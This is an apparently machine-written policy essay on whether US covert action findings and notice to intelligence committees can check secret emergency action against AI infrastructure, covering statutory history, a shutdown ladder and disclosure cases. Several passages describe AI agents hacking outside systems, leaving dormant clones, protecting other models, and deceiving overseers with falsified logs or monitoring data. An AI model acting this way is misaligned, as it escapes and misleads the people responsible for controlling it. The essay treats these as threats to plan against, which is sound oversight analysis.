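# Covert action findings and intelligence committee notification as a check on secret emergency action against AI infrastructure

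## How covert action findings and notice to Congress work

Under United States law, a covert action is a government activity that aims to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the American role hidden. The president can order one quickly and without telling the public. Before it starts, he must normally sign a finding, a written determination that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, though in especially sensitive cases he may tell only eight senior legislators, known as the Gang of Eight. These rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the United States Code.

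Congress wrote the covert action rules with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in mind, and operations such as arming rebels or funding foreign political parties, but they cover more than that. A president who wanted to secretly cripple a foreign data center, or corrupt an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) on a foreign company's servers, would in many cases have to make a finding and inform someone in Congress. The procedure is therefore an obvious candidate for restraining secret emergency action against AI infrastructure, meaning the data centers, chips, networks and power supply used to train or run AI models, as well as the models' weights. How much restraint it offers depends on the exact wording, much of which Congress chose after learning too late about earlier operations.

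### Covert action before 1974

The CIA took up covert action in 1948. For the next quarter century, no statute required the president to approve an operation personally or to tell Congress about it. Small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees provided what supervision there was. L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general, reconstructed their dealings with the agency in the CIA's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008). He found no documents showing that anyone consulted them, before or afterwards, about the 1953 coup in Iran, the 1954 coup in Guatemala or the support for Indonesian rebels a few years later. He thinks the subcommittees' leaders probably heard something informally.

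The earliest advance briefing on record concerned the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles on the island. On March 10, 1961, Allen Dulles, then the agency's director, told a House subcommittee about a force of roughly a thousand men. Several members asked how so few could defeat a Cuban army of 200,000. Dulles expected the exiles to set off a general uprising. The landing went ahead the next month despite the members' doubts, but no uprising came, and the fighting was over in two days.

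Some operations were known much more widely in Congress. More than 50 senators received information about the CIA's paramilitary program in Laos, and the subcommittees approved money for it. When the program became public in 1971, Senator Stuart Symington, whom the agency had briefed for years, called it "a secret war." In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende from taking office as president of Chile, both through propaganda and political funding and by arranging a military coup. Snider found no sign in the agency's records that any subcommittee heard about either effort at the time. In April 1974 William Colby, by then the CIA's director, described the propaganda and funding to a House subcommittee but told only its chairman about the coup plan. Representative Michael Harrington read the transcript and told the press its main points.

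In April 1976, a Senate investigation led by Frank Church reported that the CIA had run more than 900 major covert projects since 1961, along with several thousand smaller ones, and that nobody outside the agency had ever reviewed three-quarters of them. The committee also looked for proof that presidents had ordered the assassination plots of the period. It found no documents showing such orders, though people at the agency believed they were carrying out wishes from the highest level of government. Requiring the president to sign for each operation addresses this problem by creating a record of presidential approval.

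### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1991 Act

Congress passed the first such rule, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, in December 1974. Snider treats it as a response to the Chile disclosures, while the Congressional Research Service (2008) stresses revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on operations in foreign countries, other than pure intelligence gathering, until the president found each one important to national security and reported its description and scope to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion." It covered only the CIA, did not apply during a declared war or when the president was using his powers under the War Powers Resolution, and did not require him to put the finding in writing.

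By 1980 as many as eight committees were entitled to reports on covert action, and the executive branch wanted fewer. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980) describes the bargain that followed. The executive branch would report only to the two new intelligence committees, which the Senate had set up in 1976 and the House in 1977, but it would have to notify them in advance. President Jimmy Carter's administration at first resisted advance notice and then supported the bill.

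The attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran shaped the exception. Carter had not told the committees about the mission beforehand because he feared a leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, took this as distrust and suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, so that somebody in Congress would know. Senator Daniel Inouye proposed the language that named eight leaders. The committee said it wanted to keep very sensitive operations secret while giving the president people to consult, who would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions."

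The next rewrite came after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the profits to Nicaraguan rebels. In 1987 Reagan issued a directive that required written findings and banned retroactive ones. The Congressional Research Service (2006) points out that a president can revise or revoke such a directive without asking Congress. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill that would have set a 48-hour limit for telling the committees when the president had given no prior notice, but it did not become law. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the first version of a broader reform in 1990, and Congress enacted a second version in August 1991. It repealed Hughes-Ryan, wrote the ban on oral and retroactive findings into statute, and gave covert action its first statutory definition.

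In *Intelligence Oversight*, Conner plays down the change. The majority of the committees that investigated Iran-Contra blamed individuals for failing to observe the law and found no deficiency in the law itself, and he reads the 1991 Act as simply giving existing requirements a statutory basis. That seems a fair description of the Act's content, but it understates the importance of the statutory basis, because a president cannot withdraw a statute the way he can withdraw an inconvenient directive, on the same day.

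### What section 3093 requires

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the current section of the U.S. Code, gives the decision to the president and names no one else who may make it. The president must determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The old spending rule remains in section 3094(c) and now bars every agency from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding.

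The finding must be in writing. If the president must act immediately and there is no time to draft one, the president may decide first, but someone must make a written record of the decision at that moment and turn it into a written finding as soon as possible, within 48 hours. The 48-hour limit applies to writing the finding, not to notifying Congress, although the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) conflates the two in its summary. Apart from this exception, a finding cannot authorize an action that has already happened.

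The president must name in the finding every government agency that he authorizes to fund the operation or take a significant part in it. Staff from agencies other than the CIA must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules. The president must also state whether he expects any third party outside the government to fund the operation or play a significant role, but he doesn't have to name the third party. This clause appears to exclude contractors, so a cloud company would probably not count as a third party if it helped under a government contract, but would if it helped as a favor.

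A finding may not authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute. The clause that sets this limit does not mention foreign law. Subsection (f) forbids covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. Subsection (e) defines covert action and excludes intelligence gathering and traditional military, diplomatic and law enforcement activities, among others.

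The president must ordinarily report the finding in writing to both committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins. Agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, must afterwards keep the committees "fully and currently informed," including about significant failures, and must hand over material on request. Both of these continuing duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

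If the president determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, he may report instead to the Gang of Eight:

- the chairs of the two intelligence committees,
- the ranking minority members of the same committees,
- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House,
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

The president may include other congressional leaders in this limited notice. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 Act wanted him to limit notice only for operations of such "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about them. They expected him to restrict knowledge within the executive branch just as tightly. This standard appears in their explanatory statement but not in the statute.

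Because the seats go with offices, each party normally holds four. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. Many of the seats will therefore change hands when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but the split should stay even. The president is required to give a copy of the signed finding only to the two committee chairs, whichever form of notice he uses. When one party controls both chambers, both chairs come from that party.

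Congress tightened the Gang of Eight option in 2010. The House committee had wanted to take the decision to limit notice away from the president, but the House accepted the Senate's milder text after the Obama administration threatened a veto. The president must now give written reasons for limiting access and keep a record of which legislators received the finding and when. He must also tell every member of the committees that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it. Either committee can demand the legal basis for an operation.

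Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to all committee members or submit fresh written reasons for keeping it closed. Fresh reasons start another 180 days, and there is no limit on renewals. The reasons go only to the same eight people who already have access to the finding, so the excluded members have no right to read them. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 account describes the reasons as going to the whole committee, but the statute doesn't require this. The excluded members do know that there is something to ask about, which they might not have known before 2010.

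The statute also covers cases in which the president gives no advance notice. In 1980 Colby gave the Senate committee the example of a cable that arrives in the middle of the night with an opportunity of vast importance and needs a reply within three hours. A president who acts first must "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The two branches have long disputed how much time "a timely fashion" allows. The Congressional Research Service reads the statute to mean that he cannot combine the two exceptions, so if he gives the Gang of Eight no advance notice, he must later report to the full committees.

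Operations change after approval, and subsection (d) deals with that. The president must report any significant change, or any significant new undertaking under an old finding, in the same way as he reports a finding. When he judges whether an undertaking is significant he has to consider, among other things:

- whether it carries a significant risk of loss of life,
- whether it expands existing authorities or costs a great deal,
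- whether exposure would seriously damage diplomatic relations.

In practice the president makes such changes in a memorandum of notification, which amends or extends a finding. Since 2014 the president has also had to have a written plan for responding to leaks about each type of activity.

### Notice without consent

Congress does not vote at any point in this process. The committees are told about a covert action, but it does not need their approval, and their objection does not stop it. When the Senate created its committee in 1976, Senator Howard Baker stressed that the resolution called for consultation "but not prior consent or approval." The 1980 Act repeated the point, and section 3091 still provides that nothing in these laws makes the committees' approval a condition for starting an operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the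 Intelligence Community* (2018) likewise states that Congress has no statutory power to veto a covert action when it receives the finding.

Legislators must rely on persuasion and money to influence covert action. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, testified in 1980 that the committees' reviews had a beneficial influence on how the CIA carried out its operations. Turner had reason to praise the committees because he was asking for a better oversight law, but Colby similarly told the same committee that talking to legislators first helped the executive branch avoid a loud repudiation later.

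Congress's control of funding is a slow check on covert action. A new covert action usually draws on the CIA's reserve for contingencies, which Congress has already filled, so the president can begin without asking for funds. Congress can refuse to refill the reserve or can forbid spending on a particular operation, as it did with Angola. President Gerald Ford signed a finding in July 1975 to support two factions in the civil war there. Senators who had received notice under Hughes-Ryan grew uneasy, and in February 1976 a ban on further funds became law. According to the CIA history, Congress had never before ended a covert action that way. The ban came about seven months after the finding, while an operation to disable a computing cluster might be over in an afternoon.

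The House of Representatives' conference report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) includes a section under which authorizing funds does not create authority for any intelligence activity that the Constitution and laws do not otherwise allow. A president therefore cannot rely on funding alone as legal authority for such an activity.

### The general reporting duty and the Gang of Four

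Most intelligence activity is not covert action, and the president signs no finding for it. Section 3091 makes the president responsible for keeping the two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities in general, a phrase Congress borrowed from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Section 3092, titled *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* in the U.S. Code, places the same duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the agency heads, including for significant anticipated activities and significant failures. They must report these in writing, state the facts and explain why they matter. An internal directive generally gives an agency 14 days to report after the agency itself determines that something is reportable.

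The president's signature on a covert action finding identifies who is accountable for the decision. Under the general reporting duty, an official can report late or conclude in good faith that there is nothing to report, and there is no presidential signature to show that anyone at the top considered the question.

The executive branch often briefs only the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees on its most sensitive collection programs. These "Gang of Four" briefings rest on custom. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) found no basis for them in any statute or in either committee's rules. The briefings are generally oral. They require no presidential determination about vital interests and no written reasons, and no 180-day deadline applies. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee,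 complained that during George W. Bush's presidency he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert into such restricted sessions. Some critics call the practice unlawful because no statute authorizes it. Its defenders, who have included nominees to lead the agencies, cite the "due regard" language in section 3092. The committees' leaders have mostly accepted the practice.

### From proposal to review

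Congress regulated the middle and the end of the process closely. What happens before the president signs is mostly executive branch practice. In order, the steps are these:

1. Officials propose a response and decide whether it has to be secret.
2. They work out which legal authority covers it, and whether it counts as covert action at all.
3. Executive branch lawyers review the plan.
4. The president signs the finding, or decides at once and completes the paperwork within 48 hours.
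5. He reports it to the committees or the Gang of Eight before the operation starts, or to the full committees afterwards.
6. The legislators who know question it, object to it or go after its funding.
7. The president reports significant changes and revisits any limit on access every 180 days, while legislators try to judge whether what officials tell them is true.

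## Deciding whether a response to an AI emergency needs to be secret

Section 3093 requires the president to determine that a covert action is necessary, but not to explain separately why the American role should stay hidden or when it could be disclosed. In practice, the officials who draft the proposal decide whether it should be secret. "This has to be secret" is a vague request, because they may want to hide the fact that the government acted, the target, the method, the evidence, or the legal basis. A good reason to hide one of these often doesn't justify hiding the others.

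### What is secret, and from whom

A government mostly needs to hide that it is acting before it acts, from anyone who could move or defend the target. Afterwards the event is usually visible, and the government can hide only that it was responsible. It might want to hide that for years if exposure would bring retaliation. The target's identity stays secret for less time, because the operator of a disabled site finds out at once. Hiding it from everyone else makes sense while the government plans to act against more sites, or while other attackers could exploit the same weakness.

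The case for long secrecy is strongest for methods, because the government may want to use a technique again and criminals may want to copy it. That case no longer holds once defenders have fixed the vulnerability or the adversary has worked out what happened.

Evidence includes both what the government has learned and how it learned it. Intelligence agencies have good reason to protect their sources, and they do so for years. But a conclusion and the level of confidence in it seldom identify a source. The source's safety is also a reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a legislator or judge with the right clearance.

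The case for secrecy is weakest for the legal basis of the response, because naming a statute gives an adversary nothing to act on. A legal memorandum may also describe the operation, but officials can black out those passages, even though the Justice Department may keep the whole opinion secret.

### Sabotage, stolen weights and an agent that reads the news

Sabotaging a foreign data center requires the most secrecy, because an operator who learns of the plan can copy the model elsewhere or block the saboteurs' access. Once the machines fail, only how it was done and who did it are still secret, and hiding who did it may be dangerous.

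*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises run by RAND, a research organization, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior national security advisers. They had to respond to a cyberattack by an unknown attacker that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI agent. They doubted that the United States could prepare for a fight with China and cooperate with it at the same time. Players in all four sessions wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI.

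The exercise cast the United States as the victim, so it offers only indirect evidence about American sabotage. Still, Chinese officials faced with a disabled data center would have to make the same guess, and could guess wrong. If Washington wanted to stop a runaway system rather than set back a rival, it might do better to tell the Chinese government about the operation and keep only the method secret.

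Stolen model weights are hard to recover because a thief can copy them. Seizing one server achieves little if another copy survives, and advance warning of a search gives the thief time to make more. The search therefore has to stay secret until investigators believe they have found every copy, which they may never know for certain. The developer has to be involved from the start because it is best able to recognize its own model, and cloud providers may have to check their machines. The theft itself does not need to stay secret, since the thief already knows about it and other developers could use the warning.

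An AI agent might also pick up news of a planned shutdown and act on it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. In the adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to the response. In an accidental case, many automated systems might interact faster than people can supervise them. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. These work even if everyone knows about them in advance. With an adversarial system, responders have to keep the plan off every channel the system can read until the shutdown is complete. They may have to keep their detection methods secret for longer, since Gruetzemacher warns that such a system could leave dormant clones on other devices.

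Classifying the plan does not solve this problem, because classification limits which people may see a document but does not protect it from a compromised mail server or phone network. Players in one of the RAND sessions pointed out that the rogue agent in their scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need separate, trusted channels. The AI tools that officials use to draft the plan may also be a risk. Fortune (2026) reported University of California research on AI models that act to preserve one another.

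Publicizing the general plan may also help deter an adversarial AI system. Gruetzemacher thinks that credible containment measures and resilient infrastructure would deter such a system by making it less sure that a takeover could succeed. This is speculative, because it assumes that the system makes that sort of calculation. But if this is right, a containment capability has to be known about to work as a deterrent, and only the timing and the particular target would have to stay secret.

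### A domestic shutdown and the six-rung ladder

When the government shuts down a widely used AI service at home, users notice within hours. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published in October, examines how American authorities could stop a system that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges the options on a six-rung ladder, from monitoring the system to cutting its electricity, and names the actors and the likely reasons for failure on each rung. Those actors have to know about the measure, and how it works determines who else has to know and what could stay hidden.

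| Rung | Who has to know for it to work | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer and the company deploying the system | Nearly everything. The AI system should not learn what the monitors look for |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection from the network and canceling of credentials | The developer and the cloud provider, plus outside services whose logins the agent holds | The plan, until every cancellation has taken effect; the full evidence |
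| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer, plus anyone hosting another copy | The evidence. Customers notice the outage |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | The data center operator, and a judge if the operator refuses | The evidence, under seal. Other tenants notice |
| 5. Forcing network companies to disconnect the site | Transit providers (which carry internet traffic), internet exchanges and the company renting out the data center space | How investigators traced the agent. Every company has to know the target, and its lawyers will ask for the legal basis |
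| 6. Disconnecting the site from the power grid | The utility, the grid operator and whoever controls the backup generators | How the government learned of the danger |

More people have to know about the response at higher rungs. On rung 5, a single missed network path can defeat the effort, so officials cannot safely leave a company out to protect the secret. On rung 6, a utility that cut the power without telling the site's operator might only start the backup generators. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If the operator is working with the agent or has lost control of the building's systems, the government has to find someone else who can get to the switches.

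Secrecy is easiest on the lowest rungs, where the companies can do the work themselves and the government is hardly compelling anyone. Once the government gives an order, it has to tell at least the recipient, as with its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. After a domestic shutdown, it can still hide mainly its evidence and its reason, which are what people will ask about.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

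Defenders need to know that a software or cryptographic flaw exists, but attackers would benefit from the details. If the flaw doesn't threaten anyone yet, a company can publish everything. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affected any system in production.

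In December the company was more guarded. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when." They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that the federal government's newer post-quantum standards do not share them, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

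Announcing the weaknesses but withholding the methods works here because an engineer can replace the old algorithms with the new standards without knowing which of the old ones is broken. It would work less well for a flaw in a single product, whose owner has to know exactly what to patch. The methods may also not stay secret for long. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The companies set no date for publishing the methods.

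The government communicated badly about the encryption flaws that AI models had found. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organizations to immediately start upgrading their encryption faster because of what AI companies had told the government in private. The same day, it joined two other federal offices in a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Yet in a notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrencies plunged. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that people did not need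 to hoard food.

That week, the public lacked a consistent account of how bad the problem was. The agencies could have agreed on one without revealing any mathematics. Some of the alarm would probably have come anyway, since investors had a real discovery to worry about.

A laboratory that keeps a method secret may still be able to prove that it works. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), about the July findings, explains that outsiders can easily check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify, because even with a machine-checkable proof, an expert often has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. For a full attack, a laboratory might not have to hand over its code. A reviewer could generate a new key pair, keep the private key secret, and ask the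 laboratory to forge a signature, which would show that the attack works without revealing the method.

### The Medicare portal breach

In OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website, the problem was instead that the party that most needed the information got it late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to access one health agency's non-public data, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

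OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose the breach, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026).

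OpenAI deliberately withheld information during at most one part of the delay. For up to 54 days, as far as the documents show, the company had not noticed what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia. It would have been sensible to keep the flaw from the public until the agency had fixed it, but there was no such reason to keep it from the agency, which had a vulnerable server online and was the only party able to repair it. The last nine days were largely the government's fault, though OpenAI could have sent its report to a better address. The messages also show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before the government was ready.

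### The case for secrecy, and the worry about weak evidence

Secrecy is best justified when a particular party would use the information to defeat the response, such as a thief with copies of the weights or an adversarial agent with internet access. The risk of copycats justifies withholding a working attack until defenders have fixed the vulnerability it exploits. Protecting a human source inside a foreign laboratory may justify keeping secret for decades how the government knew.

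Fear of public panic is a weaker reason for secrecy. Players in two of the four RAND sessions worried about how the public would react, but they asked for messaging plans. They disagreed about what to tell people to do. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members while criminals exploited a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organizations more useful than broad warnings or silence. These are opinions formed in a game, but the confusion of early December supports the same conclusion.

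Disclosing an incident can also help others find similar ones. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after it became public that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability, whereas an outside vendor had mistakenly given Claude internet access. Anthropic therefore did not need the technical details of OpenAI's incident to find its own problem.

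Critics suspect that secrecy more often hides weak evidence than protects good evidence. This is hard to establish because the two look the same from the outside. But the evidence in an AI emergency is likely to be weak. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and set up protected channels for whistleblowers at AI companies. In the European exercises, officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Their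 government had also funded that developer, so moving against it meant admitting a failure, which would be a motive for secrecy unrelated to security.

A small group is also easier to fool, because fewer people have to be wrong. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or feed its operators false monitoring data. The people who questioned the numbers in the Bay of Pigs plan were legislators from outside the CIA. The government can still keep evidence from the public, but someone who had no part in proposing the action should examine it first.

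### A test for secrecy

Officials who want secrecy should have to answer these questions in writing, separately for the fact of the action, the target, the method, the evidence and the legal basis:

1. Who exactly must not know this, and what would they do if they did? "Adversaries" is too vague. "The agent, which could copy itself to another server" is an answer.
2. Could they find out anyway, for instance from the outage itself?
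3. Who has to know for the measure to work, or to protect themselves?
4. What event will end the secrecy?
5. Who outside the group proposing the action has checked the evidence?

If they cannot answer the first or fourth question for an item, they should publish it. If the second answer is yes, secrecy can help only until discovery. If the fifth answer is blank, that is a reason to bring in a reviewer before acting, or immediately afterwards if there is no time to do so first.

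Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario that can be used to test whether a response needs to be secret. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins.

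The plan must be kept secret from the agent, so the plan and the target should stay off any network it can reach until the site is offline. The data center operator has to know beforehand. The hospitals and utilities have to know as soon as the site is down, because the agent has created logins on their systems that they must find and cancel. That means informing hundreds of organizations, so the government may as well announce the shutdown the same day. Investigators could withhold how they recognize the agent until they have ruled out other copies. Someone independent should compare the evidence with the victims' records, since the firm's logs are worthless. The government can publish the legal basis with the announcement, because by then the agent is offline and no one else could use the legal citation to do harm.

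## Which secret actions against AI infrastructure the covert action law covers

Congress defined covert action by whether the government is trying to influence conditions abroad and whether it means to hide its role. The size of the operation and the danger to the public make no difference. If the firm whose agent broke into the hospitals is American and rents its servers in Virginia, the president can secretly have the servers shut down without signing a finding, but he may need one if they are in Singapore.

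### Conditions abroad and a hidden role

In the definition of covert action in 50 U.S.C. § 3093(e), "abroad" describes the conditions the government wants to influence, not where officials work. A CIA officer in Virginia who corrupts model weights on a server in Shenzhen is trying to influence conditions abroad. The same is arguably true of an officer who persuades an American cloud company to secretly ruin a foreign army's training runs, even though nobody involved leaves the United States.

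An operation against a runaway AI system is harder to classify. Suppose the government finds a copy of one on a commercial server in Rotterdam and secretly deletes it. A government lawyer could argue that the aim is to protect hospitals at home and that any effect on the Dutch economy is incidental. That argument wouldn't work for destroying a rival's training cluster, because the aim there is to set the rival back. The statute sets no threshold for how much influence counts, and it is hard to see who could take the question to court.

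The definition also requires that the government intend its role not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly." The Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action Policy May Need Updating, Says CRS* quotes a distinction that the Pentagon relies on: a clandestine operation conceals the operation itself, while a covert one conceals who is behind it. Some operations do both. An attack on a Chinese data center would still fit the definition if the government told Beijing privately, because the test is public acknowledgment. It would probably fall outside the definition if the president planned from the start to announce it the same evening, but the statute has no rule for a president who plans to announce it the next year.

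### Spying, policing, diplomacy and the military

An operation is not covert action if its primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. This exempts copying a foreign laboratory's weights to test the model, but not altering them. The same hidden access often allows both, so an agency could spend years inside a foreign cluster without a finding and need one only when it decides to damage something. Traditional counterintelligence is also exempt, which would cover much of a hunt for stolen American weights but might not cover wiping foreign machines.

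The exemption for traditional law enforcement would cover the FBI when it works with foreign police to seize a server. Quietly asking an ally to cut a site's power is traditional diplomacy, which is also exempt. Other agencies can give routine support to either activity without a finding.

Congress also exempted "traditional military activities" but did not define them in the statute. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 Act explained the term in their conference report, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. A US military commander must direct and control the activity, and it must relate to hostilities that are under way or that the country's leaders have approved or begun planning for. The US role in the overall operation must also be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it, even if it never acknowledges the particular activity.

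The Senate committee had tried to explain "routine support" a year earlier in its report on the bill that President Bush refused to sign. It counted false documents, maps and property leased from unwitting owners as routine if the government would acknowledge the operation as a whole. Recruiting foreigners with access to the target country was not routine and needed a finding. By that standard, soldiers could rent a warehouse near a foreign data center without a finding before a raid that the government would acknowledge, but bribing a technician there to plug in a drive would be covert action.

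The Pentagon classifies such work as "operational preparation of the environment," a kind of traditional military activity, instead of using the committee's category. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the military applied this label to activities with the slightest connection to a theoretical future operation, and that overuse had made the distinction "all but meaningless." It made much the same complaint in 2016.

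Under the covert action statute, an operation needs a presidential finding because it is covert action. The Congressional Research Service reverses this, saying that an offensive cyber operation may count as covert action only if a finding accompanies it. That is probably an accurate description of practice, because the executive branch chooses the legal route, and its choice determines whether there is a finding.

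### The ban on influencing American politics

Subsection (f) bars the president from sabotaging a Chinese laboratory to frighten Congress into passing an AI law, or from corrupting a foreign chatbot so that its American users hear his side of a debate.

The ban in subsection (f) depends on intent. If the CIA corrupted a foreign model to mislead a foreign army, some Americans who used the same model would also get false answers. The operation would still be lawful under that subsection as long as its purpose was not to mislead Americans.

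The law restricts only covert action, which by definition aims at conditions abroad. A secret government order requiring an American developer to change its model's answers about an election would therefore not be covert action. The developer would have to rely on the First Amendment, which helps only if the order reaches a court.

### The military route for cyber operations

In 2018 Congress greatly widened the military exception for cyber operations. Under section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity, so it needs no finding even when the government intends never to acknowledge it.

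The president or the Secretary of Defense must authorize the operation. It must also be part of a military operation plan, defend American networks, facilities or other assets against attack, or support "information related capabilities." The clause on operation plans adds "as directed by the President or the Secretary," which could be read broadly to cover anything either of them orders, or more narrowly to cover only operations tied to an approved plan. Either way, the operation can take place outside any war, because Congress affirmed that the military may act in cyberspace "short of hostilities."

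The conferees who wrote this rule complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating whether such operations needed a finding, while the Pentagon could propose only operations that it was willing to conduct openly. They saw no reason to allow secret military activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace. Their comparison leaves out the 1991 condition that the American role in the overall operation be apparent or that the government intend to acknowledge it, and Section 394 does not impose that condition.

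It does not approve any particular operation either. *The Domestic Legal Framework*, a Hoover Institution analysis of military cyber law, distinguishes rules about who may authorize an operation from "transparency rules" that compel the executive branch to share information with Congress. Section 394 mostly changes the transparency rules. The Secretary still needs proper authority to act, but he reports to different legislators and does so after the operation.

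Under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense has 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation" to send written notice of it to the defense committees in Congress. Those committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. They do not include the intelligence committees, although a few legislators sit on both kinds of committee.

An operation qualifies as sensitive only if the armed forces intend it to have a cyber effect against a country or a foreign terrorist organization, outside acknowledged hostilities. It must also carry a medium or high risk of an outcome such as collateral damage, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the Secretary chooses to include it anyway. Neither a private company's cluster nor a runaway AI system on a rented server clearly counts as "a country," so the 48-hour rule may not apply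 to operations against them.

Section 396 closes part of this gap by requiring notice within 48 hours whenever the military uses as a weapon a cyber capability it has approved for that purpose, whatever the target. But operators who use stolen passwords and ordinary administrative commands may not have used a weapon. That would leave only the quarterly briefing on military cyber operations, which the defense committees could receive up to three months later.

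Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the section's definition in 2021, but his point still seems to hold, because soldiers who secretly gain access to a data center's cooling controls for later use may not yet intend any cyber effect.

### A secret order to an American company

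The covert action law is an even weaker check on a secret order at home. When the government tells an American laboratory to stop running a model, it is usually trying to change conditions in the United States. An order with that aim is not covert action, because the legal definition covers only efforts to influence conditions "abroad," so none of the duties in section 3093 apply. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models did not require a finding either.

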